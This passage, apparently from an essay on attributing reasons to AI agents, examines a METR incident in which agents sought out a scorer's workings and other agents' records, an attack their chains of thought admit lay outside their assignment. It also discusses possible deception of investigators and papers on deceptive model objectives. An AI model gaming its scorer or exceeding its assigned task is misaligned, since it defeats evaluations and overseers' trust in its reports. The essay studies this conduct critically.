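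The main motive can't be determined from these figures, since at least 86 of the agents must have had both of the most common labels. METR therefore used a further classification, in which about 60% of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want the records in order to learn about the scorer. They also pointed out that many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible. This fits the proposed motive, because an agent that thinks a problem has no solution has little reason to look for one.

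By the likelihood test, the chains of thought are better evidence than a later explanation would have been, because the agents wrote them while deciding what to do. They also contain many unflattering admissions, such as that the attack was outside the agents' assignment. Like the hooverer's confession, these are unlikely to have been written to make a good impression. METR looked for signs that agents were shaping their chains of thought to fool the scorer and found none.

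The checks were less independent than the amount of material suggests. The messages and the chains of thought came from the same agents, and one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, interpreted both. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted an agent's point of view uncritically, and it was one of the models involved in the incident. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not have time to inspect the labels carefully, and they warn that some may be wrong. They were also less confident overall about this incident than about simpler ones. They could not rerun the main model under changed conditions because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

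*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) gives a more general reason for caution. It argues that researchers often describe models as having beliefs and goals when their findings don't justify this. In one study, for example, researchers asked models whether a transcript came from a test, and called their success "evaluation awareness". The paper also points out that a model has no single character and can take on many roles. Perhaps, then, the agents were only writing what a determined competitor would write. But an agent that plays such a role for days, and acts accordingly, has at least the dispositions that go with the motive. The evidence doesn't justify a word much stronger than METR's "seemed".

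### What each account would require

On a behaviour-based account, the motive has to fit what the agents would have done in other circumstances. If the motive is right, they would have lost most of their interest in Hugging Face had they already known exactly how the scorer worked, and they would have kept looking if offered the answers but no information about the scorer. Someone who holds this view can accept a stated reason without any evidence about activations. But if two reasons fit the pattern of behaviour equally well, no further fact settles which was the agent's reason, so the agent's explanation can't be evidence of such a fact.

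An internal-state account allows for such a fact but requires more to establish it. A state must have represented the aim of understanding the scorer and helped to produce the behaviour. Ideally, researchers would find that state in the activations, alter it, and see whether the agent acted differently. Nobody can do this with Ruth, so even someone who believes in inner causes has to judge her by what she does and says.

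*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies Davidson's distinction to models and requires causal evidence that the objective we attribute to a system organises its behaviour. It also asks whether the objective belongs to the system itself. If researchers instruct a model to pursue a deceptive aim and it deceives someone, their instruction may explain everything it does. The paper concedes that none of the experiments it tested could show that such an objective came from the model. Where the objective came from matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame and what to expect next time, but it matters less for identifying the reason, because people often act on aims that others have given them. Pleasing her grandmother can still be why Ruth smiled, even if her mother told her to smile.

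On a commitment view, the agent has to stand by what it says. If Ruth tells Tom that she was pleased to see him and then avoids him all evening, she has to explain herself or take it back. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, takes a similar standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that giving a reason means taking on commitments and repairing or withdrawing them when they conflict. Muhammad applies it to one short answer by Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. A single answer can't show much about models in general, but the standard is a reasonable test for them. A user could point out that the restaurant is next to a railway line and see whether the model withdraws its claim that the restaurant is quiet, changes its recommendation, or ignores the objection.

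A model can pass this test in one conversation and still not be bound in the next by what it said, unless it has some record of the first or its developers have trained it to behave consistently. To find out why it recommended the restaurant, the user would still need to know whether it would have said "because it's quiet" even if quietness had played no part in the recommendation.
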